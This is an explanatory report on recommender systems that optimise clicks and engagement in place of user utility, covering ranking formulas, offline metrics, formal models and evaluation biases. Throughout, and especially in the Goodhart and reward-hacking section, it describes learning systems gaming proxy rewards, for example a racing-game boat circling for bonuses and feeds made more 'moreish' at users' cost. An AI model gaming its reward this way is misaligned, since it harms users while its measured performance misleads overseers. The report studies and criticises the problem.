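# Recommender systems that optimise clicks and ratings instead of user utility: the evidence, and what utility-based benchmarks can detect

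## How recommenders learn from clicks and ratings, and how a proxy can fail

A recommender system is software that chooses or orders items, such as videos, products or stocks, for a particular user. Examples include the YouTube homepage, social network feeds and the suggested products in an online shop. Researchers usually define the system's task in terms of benefit to the user. Sun (2025), in *Are We Solving a Well-Defined Problem?*, traces the standard definition to a survey by Adomavicius and Tuzhilin. In that definition, a function r(u, i) measures how useful item i is to user u, and the system should offer each user the item with the highest r. But nobody has a record of r. Adomavicius and Tuzhilin noted that a rating usually stands in for it, and according to Sun, most later work infers it only from whether the user interacted with the item.

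A recommender learns from a proxy, a measurable quantity that its builders optimise in place of the one that matters. Here, that is utility, meaning how good a recommendation is for the user. A system can get steadily better at the proxy without benefiting its users.

### The training loop

The raw material is a log of relevance signals: recorded actions that developers take as signs that an item suited the user. Explicit signals are deliberate verdicts such as star ratings. Implicit ones are by-products of use, such as clicks, purchases and time watched. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025)

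 describes the trade-off between them. Explicit signals are clear but scarce, because most people do not bother to rate things. Implicit signals are plentiful and noisy: a click can be an accident, a purchase can be a gift, and a user who never touched an item may simply never have seen it.

Some users also click or skip on purpose to steer their feeds. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, found this in interviews with 34 active users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok). In the paper's opening example, a student whose feed has become repetitive skips quickly past videos of a kind she normally enjoys, hoping for something different. A model that treats every skip as dislike would underestimate how much she likes those videos.

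Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, pieced together from public documents what happens next on the large platforms. Automated moderation removes forbidden items, and a cheap first pass cuts what is left to perhaps 500 candidates. A ranking stage then gives each candidate a score, and a last stage shuffles the order a little, for instance to avoid five posts in a row on one subject. Most of the learning that matters here sits in the ranking stage. Its models train on past engagement (the clicks, likes and time spent that recommendations produce), and their objective is accurate prediction: if this user sees this item, how likely is a click, a comment, a share? The score is mainly a weighted sum of the answers:

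score = w₁ · P(click) + w₂ · P(comment) + w₃ · P(share) + …

The platform chooses the weights, and some can be negative, such as the weight for a tap on "see fewer posts like this". Thorburn and colleagues say that no real platform optimises engagement alone. The formula usually has other terms, such as a penalty for probable ad farms.

X, formerly Twitter, published code for its recommender in 2025, and Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced a post through it in *A Code-Level Audit of X*. The "For You" feed starts from about 1,700 candidate posts. A model predicts 15 engagement probabilities for each post, and their weighted sum is the post's base score. The release omits the production weights and sets every weight to zero by default, so outsiders can see which kinds of engagement X predicts but not which ones it rewards. A 2023 document that Bekavac and Mayer also discuss counted a reply as worth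 27 likes. In January 2026, X published newer code with a ranking model adapted from the language model Grok-1, as PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops*.

*Beyond Collaborative Filtering* (Sun, 2024) describes a feedback loop in which the user picks an item from the first list, the pick joins the user's history, and the model uses the longer history to produce the second list. Part of the data a recommender learns from therefore results from what it showed earlier.

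### Scoring a ranking

Developers commonly test a model on old logs before deploying it. They hide an item that a user chose, have the model rank it among other candidates, and check its position. For example, the model might rank five films and place the one the user watched third.

The hit rate, HR@K, is the share of test cases in which the chosen item is among the first K. In our case the chosen item ranks third, which is a miss at K = 2 and a hit at K = 3. *Learning to Hash for Recommendation* (2024) gives the example of 60 out of 100 users finding their item in the top five, which makes HR@5 60%. Hit rate doesn't depend on the item's position within the first K, but mean reciprocal rank (MRR) does. Each case scores one divided by the rank of the chosen item, here 1/3, and MRR is the average score over all cases.

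Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) can handle several items of differing worth. The worth of the item in position i is divided by log₂(i + 1), so the first five positions carry weights of 1, 0.63, 0.5, 0.43 and 0.39. NDCG is the sum of these weighted worths divided by the sum for the best possible order. With a single correct item of worth 1, the best sum is always 1, as *Not All Is Lost* (2026) points out, so ranking the correct film third gives a score of 0.5.

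All three measures take the recorded choice as the right answer. Whether the user enjoyed the film does not enter into any of them.

### Thirty clicks against fifteen satisfied people

The item that gets more clicks can give users less utility, as a made-up example shows. Utility here is the number of people who click an item and are glad afterwards that they did. A platform shows item A to 100 people and item B to 100 similar people. Thirty people click A, and 6 of them are glad afterwards. Twenty click B, and 15 are glad.

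A model that predicts clicks accurately gives A a score of 0.30 and B a score of 0.20, and the ranker puts A first. Now use the 50 recorded clicks as test cases and compare the two possible orders:

| Measure | A first | B first |
|---|---:|---:|
| HR@1, on all 50 clicks | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| MRR, on all 50 clicks | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| NDCG, on all 50 clicks | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Glad people per 100 shown the top item | 6 | 15 |

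Every click-based measure gives a higher score to the order that serves fewer people, and a live experiment that counted clicks would produce the same result. The model is not at fault in the ordinary sense, since its predictions are exactly right. Finer personalisation would not fix the problem by itself, because a model that estimates click probabilities for each person still puts the more clickable item first for that person.

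If only the 21 clicks that people were glad of are kept as test cases, HR@1 becomes 0.29 with A first and 0.71 with B first, so the formulas aren't at fault either. This report uses "utility grounding" to mean scoring recommendations against a measure of utility kept separate from the record of what users clicked, rated or chose. Most logs don't include such a measure.

YouTube has described a real version of item A. In 2011 a viewer looking for Wimbledon highlights might click a video whose title and thumbnail suggested match footage, and find somebody in a bedroom talking about the match. The company added watch time to its signals in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%. That drop is good evidence that clicks and watch time rank videos differently. It does not show that viewers were better off, and YouTube later decided that watch time was not enough, because people can regret the hours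 they spend watching.

### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Economists encountered this problem first. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The familiar version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the idea from Goodhart through Keith Hoskin's reformulation to Marilyn Strathern, who popularised it.

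The related term in machine learning is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve, or that harm, the purpose the reward stood for. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. The system follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. After an action it receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward. Recommenders fit this description. In *Meta Off-Policy Estimation* (2025), the situation is typically a description of the user, the action is an item or a whole ranking, and the reward is a click, a sale, retention or revenue.

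Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made part of this precise. Write J(π) for the expected total reward of policy π. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if two policies π and π′ exist such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

"Always show B" and "always show A" are such a pair, because 0.20 is less than 0.30 and 0.15 is more than 0.06. An incomplete proxy does not always have this defect. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean three rooms of equal value. If it is rewarded only for the attic and the bedroom, any choice of rooms that earns more reward is worth at least as much to the owner. If it is rewarded only for the attic, cleaning the attic earns more than cleaning the other two rooms together, although the owner values those two rooms more.

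They also proved that if every policy that acts with some randomness is allowed, the only unhackable pairs are those in which one of the two rewards is constant. Practically any proxy for clicks or satisfaction is therefore hackable, which makes the label less informative. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) argues that knowing a proxy is hackable does not show whether the policy that training actually produces is good or bad. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a stricter notion of hacking, in which the proxy correlates with the true reward under some starting policy, but optimisation breaks the correlation and leaves the true reward lower than at the start.

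The A and B example meets that standard if the starting policy is a coin flip. Under the coin flip, people who click are more likely to be glad than people who don't, because nobody is glad without clicking, and 10.5 people in 100 end up glad. Optimising clicks lowers that number to 6. If the platform had always shown A, training on clicks would have changed nothing, so the number would not have fallen.

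The harm from optimising a proxy often appears late. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together at first, then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the term "Goodharting" only for this pattern of early gains followed by losses. A flawed proxy does not always fail. Pan and colleagues built deliberately imperfect rewards for nine settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five.

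### Two routes to the same failure

A recommender's proxy can fail even without reinforcement learning. Suppose a model predicts ratings with errors that average out to zero. The system shows users the items with the highest predictions, and these tend to be items the model has overestimated. Similarly, if films are ranked by average rating, a film with only four ratings, all five stars, will outrank one that averages 4.7 over two thousand. Selecting on a proxy also selects on its noise, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) call the regressional form of Goodhart's law in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

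Recommendation researchers call this the Optimiser's Curse, and it has a partial remedy. Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2022), in *Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank*, rank by a cautious lower estimate of each list's value, which lowers the ranking of items with little data. *Pessimistic decision-making for recommender systems* takes a similar approach. This reduces errors caused by limited data, but it does not help with item A, whose click rate may be based on a million views. The error there comes from treating clicks as a measure of value to the user, and collecting more clicks will not reduce it.

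A proxy can also fail through training itself. A policy that learns by reinforcement tries actions, and training strengthens the ones that the reward overvalues. The standard example, which Skalse and colleagues cite, is a boat in a racing game that circles to collect bonus items and neglects the race. A recommendation policy has more ways to raise its reward than the boat does, because its actions can change the person who supplies the reward. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) simulates a user whose underlying taste is fixed but whose stated wishes drift towards whatever they have been consuming. An algorithm that maximises estimated satisfaction over 100 rounds therefore learns from answers that its own choices have distorted. The paper presents the simulation as a suggestive toy model, not as compelling evidence about real platforms.

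Neither route requires intent. Skalse and colleagues mention an evolutionary search that was meant to design an oscillator but instead produced a circuit that picked up radio signals from the oscillators of nearby computers. The search kept the designs that scored well, with no plan to cheat. People outside the system can also exploit a proxy deliberately, as when a video maker learns which thumbnails draw clicks. Manheim and Garrabrant class this as the adversarial form of Goodhart's law.

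### What "what users actually want" could mean

All of this assumes a true reward that the proxy can fall short of, and a recommender has at least four candidates for that reward. A good test case comes from YouTube's account, in which someone who helped build its recommender admits to spending late nights on random videos when they could have been learning a language.

Momentary choice favours the random videos, since the viewer picked them. That choice may be more than impulse. Interviewed for Tech Policy Press' *Ranking content on signals other than user engagement*, Jonathan Stray argued that people do spend more of their time on things that matter to them, and that someone who returns to a product for months or years is probably getting something out of it. Cunningham, in *Ranking by Engagement*, reports that users with engagement-ranked feeds consistently stay longer in experiments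 than users with chronological ones. But staying is also behaviour, and a habit the user dislikes would produce it too. Even a sincere click reveals little about how much the user values the item, which is partly why *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) calls engagement signals "only a crude proxy" for utility.

Stated preference, what a person says they want or value when asked, would probably favour the language lessons. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) treats preferences that users express through controls and settings as the most robust evidence of long-term value where such data exist. But only a fraction of people use these controls, and Li and colleagues cite research suggesting that more expressive users are overrepresented in explicit feedback. Someone who signs up for a course may also not want to study when tired at eleven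 at night. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan model this as a conflict between an impulsive self and a reflective self, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Treating the reflective self as the real user is a philosophical position that logs of clicks or answers cannot confirm.

When people make a considered judgement after the outcome, they have the advantage of knowing what they got. Sun's example of a purchase that the buyer later returns shows how much a measurement at the moment of choice can miss. But it is hard to know when to ask. A survey straight after a video measures how the video felt, and the consequences of financial or medical advice may take years to appear. Hindsight also mixes the quality of a recommendation with luck, because a sensible investment can lose money and its owner may then regret it for bad reasons.

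The last candidate is a result measured from outside, such as a vocabulary test, a job or the return on a portfolio. It does not depend on the user's mood or memory, but someone has to decide which result counts, and it may not be the one the user cares about. Sun notes that job platforms may never observe what came of a recommendation, and for a comedy sketch there may be no outside result to measure. YouTube does overrule its viewers in some cases. It does not want to recommend a video claiming that the Earth is flat, even if a viewer reports being very satisfied with it, and it relies on human evaluators to judge quality. Even if that policy is right, it replaces the viewer's standard with another.

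## Mathematical models: when more engagement means less value to the user

The example of items A and B starts from the assumption that the more clickable item pleases fewer people. Mathematical models instead derive such outcomes from assumptions about how people choose and how a platform ranks items. Researchers can use a model to prove that certain conditions are enough to make engagement and utility diverge, but not to show how often real platforms meet those conditions.

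### Picking the top item out of a thousand

A small calculation of the author's own, with invented numbers, gives the simplest case. Suppose an item's click appeal C is the sum of its quality Q and its bait B, where bait is anything that draws clicks without making the item better, such as a misleading thumbnail. The item's value to the user, V, is its quality minus a penalty for the bait:

C = Q + B

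V = Q − cB

Here c is the harm that one unit of bait does to the user. Q and B vary independently from item to item, and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An item picked at random therefore has an expected value of 0.

A platform with 1,000 items shows the one with the highest C. C has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and the largest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the item shown has an average C of about 4.58. Quality and bait contribute equally to the spread of C, so on average each accounts for half of the 4.58. The expected value to the user is 4.58(1 − c)/2.

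| Harm per unit of bait (c) | Expected V of the most clickable item | Expected V of the most valuable item |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 3.62 |
| 1.5 | −1.15 | 5.84 |

Even harmless bait reduces the value users get, because it adds noise to the ranking. At c = 0.5, ranking by clicks is much better than picking items at random, but it delivers less than a third of the available value. At c = 1.5, it is worse for users than picking at random.

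If quality and bait vary by different amounts, the expected value of an item with click appeal C is

E[V | C] = C · (var Q − c · var B) / (var Q + var B).

For items with above-average appeal, this is negative when c is greater than var Q / var B. The sign therefore depends on how much items differ in bait as well as on how harmful bait is. If video makers learn to write more misleading titles and var B doubles, the threshold halves without any change to the ranking code.

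Past the threshold, a bigger catalogue lowers the expected value of the top item. When c = 1.5, that value is −0.54 with 10 items and −1.72 with a million. The exact threshold depends on the normal distribution. If a few items contain extreme amounts of bait and no item has comparably extreme quality, the top item in a large enough catalogue is almost pure bait, and any c above zero eventually does damage as the catalogue grows.

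### An impulsive self and a reflective self

The calculation does not explain why anybody would keep choosing bait. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A considerate host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away. Similarly, the platform in the paper's model tries to maximise the user's utility but observes only how long people stay.

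The user scrolls through a stream of items, and two decision-makers share control. "System 2" is reflective. Each item gives it an average value of v but takes up time in which the user could have done something else worth W. After each item, there is a probability q that system 2 still wants more. Otherwise, further items give it no value. "System 1" is impulsive and acts faster. With probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the "moreishness" of the content, an item appeals to system 1 and the user moves on to the next one without deliberating. System 2 can leave only when system 1 loses interest.

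A session therefore has two phases. Until system 2 has had enough, the user consumes 1/(1 − q) items on average, with a net gain of v − W from each. After that, the user stays until an item fails to grip system 1. This lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of them costs W and returns nothing. Adding the phases gives

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

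System 2 can estimate its expected utility in advance. If that is negative, the user never opens the app, and both quantities are zero.

Moreishness lengthens the session and lowers utility. The table shows this for W = 1, v = 1.5 and a starting q of 0.9 (the numbers are illustrative and not from the paper).

| Content | Items per session | Net utility to system 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting point, p = 0 | 10 | 5 |
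| More moreish, p = 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| p = 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| p = 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| p = 0.85 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |
| More lasting interest: p = 0, q = 0.933 | 15 | 7.5 |

Suppose the platform runs an A/B test, a live comparison of two versions, and sees sessions grow from 10 items to 15. The user's net utility may have risen by half or disappeared, and the platform cannot determine which from session lengths alone. A browser plug-in that re-ranked the feed purely for the user's benefit would have the same problem if it could observe only behaviour.

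Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform varies only the moreishness of its content, the setting that produces the longest sessions gives the user zero net utility. As long as net utility is positive, slightly more moreish content still lengthens the session, so a platform that maximises session length keeps increasing moreishness until net utility reaches zero. If moreishness increases any further, the user quits "cold turkey". In the platform's data, engagement rises steadily and then collapses without warning.

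Making content more moreish does not always make users worse off, since gripping items may also be more enjoyable. The paper models this as v = v₀ + αp. With α = 0.4 and the other numbers as before, utility rises from 5 to a peak of 6 at p = 0.5, then falls to zero at about p = 0.9, where a session lasts 18.6 items. In general, utility is highest at p = 1 − √(W(1 − q)/α) if α is greater than W(1 − q), and at p = 0 otherwise. Engagement can therefore be a good guide to utility over only part of the range. A platform has to know which combinations of p, q and v its available content allows, but it does not observe any of them directly.

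Kleinberg and colleagues also tried a version in which the user's interest fades by a constant fraction with each item, and the model behaved much the same. More engagement can reduce utility even when the user has no impulsive self. With p = 0, replacing a session of 10 items worth 1.5 each with one of 20 items worth 1.2 each doubles engagement but cuts net utility from 5 to 4.

The result that utility never falls below zero is less robust, because it requires users to foresee their own lapses. Users who underestimated them would keep coming back even though the platform made them worse off, and their utility could fall well below zero. The sudden exit depends on modelling one user at a time. In a population with different tastes and alternatives, people would leave at different points, so the number of users would decline gradually.

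Counting only what system 2 wants is the most important modelling choice, because it makes the second phase pure waste by definition. A reader who thinks idle enjoyment has some value in itself would subtract less for that phase.

### A rare taste that the platform never discovers

In the model of Besbes and colleagues, users never act against their own interests. The platform shows two items per round, and the user takes the better one or does something else. Every option has a base value plus a random term that changes each round. Under the standard assumption about that random term (the multinomial logit model), the user picks item 1 with probability

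e^V₁ / (1 + e^V₁ + e^V₂),

where V₁ and V₂ are the two base values and the 1 stands for doing something else, which has a base value of zero.

Popular items have the same positive base value for everybody. Niche items are worth −1 to most people and (1 − s)/s to a small share s of fans, so their average value over all users is zero for any s. If one user in 100 is a fan, that fan values niche items at 99. Engagement counts the rounds in which the user takes one of the recommended items. Utility is the value of what the user ends up with, whether that is a recommended item or the outside option. Both measures multiply the weight of each successive round by a discount factor δ, so δ = 0 describes a platform that optimises only for the next choice, and δ = 0.99 one that optimises over about 100 rounds.

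If popular items have a base value of 1, a user shown two of them takes an item in 84% of rounds. A user who is not a fan of niche items takes an item in only 76% of rounds when shown one popular and one niche item. Besbes and colleagues prove that for any given δ, if fans are rare enough, the policy that maximises engagement shows popular items in every round and so never identifies the fans.

Their alternative, called PEAR, opens with one popular and one niche item. After each choice it updates the probability that this user is a fan, and it keeps showing mixed pairs as long as that probability is no lower than it was at the start. When fans are very rare and very keen, they pick the niche item almost every time, so any other choice marks the user as an ordinary one, who gets only popular items from then on. An ordinary user picks the niche item by chance 9% of the time and so sees about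 1.1 mixed pairs on average, which makes the search cheap. The paper compares PEAR with the popular-only policy in the limit of very rare fans:

| Discount factor δ | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

As δ approaches 1, PEAR's engagement approaches the maximum and its utility approaches that of an imaginary platform that knew every user's taste from the start, even though PEAR never measures utility.

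The 50% gain depends heavily on the assumption that the rarer fans are, the more each one enjoys the niche. Fans are a share s of users and each gains about 1/s per round, so together they add about 1 to the average, compared with 1.86 from a pair of popular items. If one user in 100 were a fan who valued niche items at 5 instead of 99, fans would add at most 0.05 to the average and most of the 50% gain would disappear.

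The conflict also requires fans to be very rare, and the more the platform values future clicks, the rarer they must be. The model's choice probabilities imply that with δ = 0.99, PEAR earns more clicks than the popular-only policy once more than about one user in 160 is a fan, because fans click nearly every time. A platform that counted clicks over a long enough period would thus find most niches out of self-interest, but it would miss extremely rare tastes and any niche whose rewards arrive after its experiments end.

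Besbes and colleagues also ran numerical tests with a smoother range of niche tastes and a platform that knows none of the values in advance. Their policy in these tests shows mixed pairs for a fixed number of rounds, then commits to whichever type the user chose more often. Engagement and utility again conflicted when strong niche tastes were rare enough, and a patient platform again gave up little engagement.

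These results depend on the model's assumption that users' choices reveal what they value. If users picked niche items on impulse, as Kleinberg's system 1 would, the same policy would keep supplying items they regret choosing.

### Users who steer the feed by refusing to watch

The models so far assume that users don't try to change their feed, but Li and colleagues' student skipped videos to do so. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out when such steering is worth the effort.

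One of the paper's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of singer X, whose songs are engaging and distracting. System 2 decides whether to accept a recommendation, and system 1 decides how long the listening lasts. The algorithm's objective is to maximise total listening time. It estimates whether the user wants X or calm music, and revises that estimate after each acceptance or refusal. Users commit to a strategy first and the algorithm then plays its best response, a setup economists call a Stackelberg game.

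Suppose that X's songs hold the listener for L_X = 30 minutes and calm music for L_calm = 10. To make calm music the better choice for the algorithm, the listener must accept X less than L_calm/L_X of the time, here one third. Otherwise X still produces more listening. But refusing has a price, because the listener gets some reward from X too. Call the two rewards r_X and r_calm, with r_calm the larger, and let γ be the factor by which the listener discounts each later round. Accepting X every time is worth r_X/(1 − γ). Refusing once and getting calm music from the next round onwards is worth γ · r_calm/(1 − γ). Refusal is better if γ is greater than r_X/r_calm. Shirali expresses this as an effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of rounds the listener takes into account:

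1/(1 − γ) > r_calm / (r_calm − r_X).

If calm music is worth 1 and X is worth 0.8, the listener must look more than 5 rounds ahead. If X is worth 0.95, the listener must look more than 20 rounds ahead. A listener with a shorter horizon accepts X every time, so nothing prompts the algorithm to change. The listener needs the longest horizon when the two options are nearly equal in value, so needing more foresight does not mean losing more. In the second case, a listener stuck with X loses only 0.05 per round.

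The condition applies when the listeners who want X have more influence over the algorithm's default recommendations. If enough people prefer calm music and would refuse X, the algorithm recommends calm music first and they don't have to give anything up. It is therefore mainly people with minority tastes who have to steer the algorithm.

Shirali then adds a button with which the listener can signal disinterest at a small cost k, such as the effort of an extra click. This separates sending a message from giving up a song. The listener can press the button whenever X comes up and still accept X just under a third of the time. For a small enough k, the required horizon falls to

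[r_calm − (r_X · L_calm/L_X − k)] / (r_calm − r_X).

With rewards of 1 and 0.8 and k = 0.05, the button shortens the horizon from 5 rounds to 3.9. The horizon would be 1.9 rounds if X held the listener for only 12 minutes, and 4.85 if it held them for 100. In this example, a "not interested" button therefore helps least against the content that holds the listener longest.

These results assume that people know what each item is worth to them, and that the algorithm has an accurate model of how each type of user behaves and so interprets refusals correctly. If it misinterpreted them, the losses from steering would be larger than the formula predicts.

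### Tastes that grow and go stale

Each model so far gives people fixed tastes. Knight, in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, describes a model, published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026, in which recommendations change what people enjoy. Enjoyment of a style rises over the first encounters, peaks, and then declines as the style becomes stale. Economists had long thought that taste builds with exposure, but they usually assumed that more familiarity always means more enjoyment. In Knight's model, low engagement can mean that the music is bad or that the listener hasn't heard enough of it yet, and high engagement may reflect quality or mere familiarity.

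A curator that maximises engagement can go wrong here in two ways. It may model the curve perfectly but evaluate its experiments over weeks or months, while appreciation for a genre takes years to develop. Or it may treat engagement as a sign of fixed quality and ignore the effect of its own past recommendations. It can then settle into what Knight calls a self-confirming equilibrium. It plays a favourite until listeners tire of it, correctly predicts that they will, and never collects the data that would show that a rest restores their enjoyment.

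Dolan (2026), in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, reports that this misinformed curator's rate of exploration eventually drops to zero. In a pattern called straddling, the curator alternates between an overplayed good item and a poor item that it shows just often enough to confirm that the item is poor. Knight supplemented the proofs with simulations of 1,000 trials each.

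Adding moderate errors to the curator's predictions improved long-run welfare, defined as the listener's total discounted enjoyment. The errors led the curator to pause overplayed items and play unfamiliar ones a few more times. According to Dolan, the benefit was clearer with three or more items, because an accurate curator never played a new and potentially excellent item enough for the listener to develop a taste for it. Large errors were harmful because the curator lost useful information.

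The result holds only with the inverted U and a curator that would otherwise explore too little. A platform can introduce variety deliberately, as Salvador (2026) points out in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored*, so the result is not an argument for inaccurate predictions in themselves. Salvador also describes Spotify tests in which a podcast recommender raised the discovery of new shows by up to 14.3%. At least one large platform is therefore still exploring, although the tests did not measure whether listeners grew bored more slowly.

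Knight's main example is hip-hop, which a modern algorithm would supposedly have dropped in 1978 because early engagement was weak. But by Knight's own account, human gatekeepers ignored the genre too. Radio stations avoided it for years after its first commercial hit, and it took two decades to become the top-selling music in America. Human curators and algorithms may both reject unfamiliar work too early.

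If tastes do grow this way, PEAR, the remedy that Besbes and colleagues propose, needs changing, because it can drop a niche after a single unfavourable choice. That is sensible if tastes are fixed, but much too soon for a listener who needs ten hearings to like something.

### Simulated feedback loops

Researchers can solve the equations for two kinds of item but not for a catalogue of thousands, so they simulate larger catalogues. In *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (2026), Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach simulated the feedback loop between users and recommenders on four datasets of films, music and online shopping. In every round, their program retrained a recommender and gave each simulated user a list of 30 items. The user picked one at random and rated it, and the program added the rating to the training data. They tested eight recommenders,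 from simple neighbourhood methods to neural networks, and repeated the simulations five times.

Some of the recommenders produced less diverse lists and favoured popular items more strongly as the rounds went by. This came from retraining on data that earlier lists had shaped, not from users preferring popular items, since the simulated users chose from their lists at random. Holzleitner and colleagues also tested two corrections that reorder each list, one that promotes less popular items and one that matches the mix of popular and obscure items in the user's history. With suitable settings, both had lasting effects. Neural models were sometimes less accurate than older methods but did well on catalogue coverage, popularity bias and fairness.

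The choice of recommender matters a great deal here, and accuracy is a poor guide to that choice. Jannach and colleagues compared 12 algorithms in a simulation and found that some with quite similar accuracy developed very different biases. Holzleitner and colleagues later built on this simulation.

None of this measures utility to the user. Every item's simulated ratings come from the same distribution, with a mean of 4, so no recommendation can leave a simulated user worse off. Narrower lists would hurt the fans in Besbes and colleagues' model and the bored listeners in Knight's, but not people who are content with the hits. In another simulation that Holzleitner and colleagues review, by Zhang and colleagues, when users relied more on recommendations, the items they consumed became more relevant to them but less diverse. Whether those users were better off overall depends on how much they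 value variety, which the simulation did not measure.

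## Offline tests on logged clicks and ratings

Most recommender research relies on offline tests rather than proofs or simulated users. In an offline test, a model predicts choices that researchers have withheld from an old log. The survey *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) explains why this method became dominant: few academics can run experiments on a live platform, laboratory studies tend to be small, and anyone can rerun a test on a public dataset.

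### Hide, predict, count

Researchers usually start by dropping users and items with very few entries in the log. They then hide part of each user's history, which can be a random sample, the last item, or everything after a certain date, and train the model on the rest. The model ranks either every item outside the user's training history or a sample of, say, 1,000, and the researchers average its hit rate or NDCG over users.

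Choices at each step of an offline test can change the result. Sun points out that most researchers ignore dates when they split the log into training and test data, so a model may train on data from June and then have to predict a choice from March. It is still unclear how much this distorts the scores. Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) report in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* that popular software toolkits produce different scores for the same algorithm even with matching settings. Some of these differences are larger than the improvements that new papers report.

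Said and colleagues make the more basic objection that the test rewards a model for finding items the user found anyway, when a recommender is meant to find better ones. Sun makes a similar point about MovieLens, the most heavily used film dataset. Its users rate films they have already watched, so a test on their ratings doesn't simulate recommending a new film.

### Items that nobody saw

Suppose a shop has two products and 1,000 visitors. Its current system picks one product at random for each visitor, showing P to 900 people and R to 100. Of those who see P, 270 click (30%), and of those who see R, 50 click (50%). R is the more clickable product, but the log contains far more clicks on P:

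| Product | Chance that a visitor sees it | Clicks in the log | HR@1 for a model that ranks it first | Corrected clicks per 1,000 visitors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| P | 0.9 | 270 | 0.84 | 300 |
| R | 0.1 | 50 | 0.16 | 500 |

Researchers call this exposure bias. The last column shows the usual correction, inverse propensity scoring, which divides each click by the probability that the system would show that item. R's 50 clicks, at a probability of 0.1, count as 500.

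Now suppose the system had never shown R. The log would contain no clicks on it, so a model that ranked R first would score zero, however good R was, while a model that copied the old system would score 1. The correction cannot help, because R has no clicks to divide and its probability of being shown is zero. Said and colleagues regard this as the core problem that such corrections leave unsolved.

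According to *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026), ordinary logs systematically underestimate a new model wherever it disagrees with the old one. To avoid part of this problem, Netflix serves a small fraction of its traffic from a randomised policy and records the exact probability of each choice. This suits the paper's task of picking artwork and previews for a title from a limited set of candidates. With a catalogue of millions, a click on an item that had a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing would count as 100,000 clicks, so the estimate would be right on average but extremely noisy.

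### What a star rating leaves out

Ratings are at least deliberate, but stars are ordinal. Five stars are better than four and four are better than three, but the scale does not define how much better. Said and colleagues note that Xavier Amatriain warned about this in 2011 and that recommender researchers still routinely average ratings as if the steps were equal.

The spacing assumed between star ratings can determine which item ranks higher. Ten people rate film X, and all give it four stars. Ten people rate film Y, and six give it five stars while four give it three.

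| Value of 3, 4 and 5 stars | Average for X | Average for Y |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3, 4, 5 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| 3, 4.5, 5 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

The second spacing suits people who see a bigger difference between "all right" and "good" than between "good" and "excellent". The ratings give no reason to prefer either spacing. Y wins if the step from three to four stars is less than 1.5 times the step from four to five, and X wins if it is more.

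If only ratings at or above a cutoff are counted, the better film can depend on the cutoff. If all of film X's ratings are four stars, while 60% of film Y's are five stars and the rest are below four, X wins by 100% to 60% with a cutoff of four, and Y wins by 60% to 0% with a cutoff of five. One film has the higher average under every possible spacing of the star levels only when, at every level, its share of ratings at or above that level is at least as large as the other film's. NDCG also depends on the spacing when it uses the number of stars as an item's worth.

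The people who rate an item are also an unusual sample. In a survey of Yahoo music users described in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012), about 65% said their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it. Most respondents rated songs they loved more often than songs they felt neutral about. *Dynamic Matrix Factorization with Priors on Unknown Values* (2015) recounts that when Yahoo asked users to rate randomly selected songs, low ratings dominated, whereas voluntary ratings were spread almost evenly over the scale.

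Logged ratings can greatly distort a song's approval when people who like it are more likely to rate it. If 300 people like a song and 700 dislike it, and 40% of the first group but only 10% of the second rate it, the log shows 120 favourable ratings and 70 unfavourable ones. The song's approval appears to be 63% when it is really 30%. Correcting this is harder than correcting for exposure, because a platform can record how likely it was to show a song, but the chance that someone rates it depends on the opinion the platform is trying to learn.

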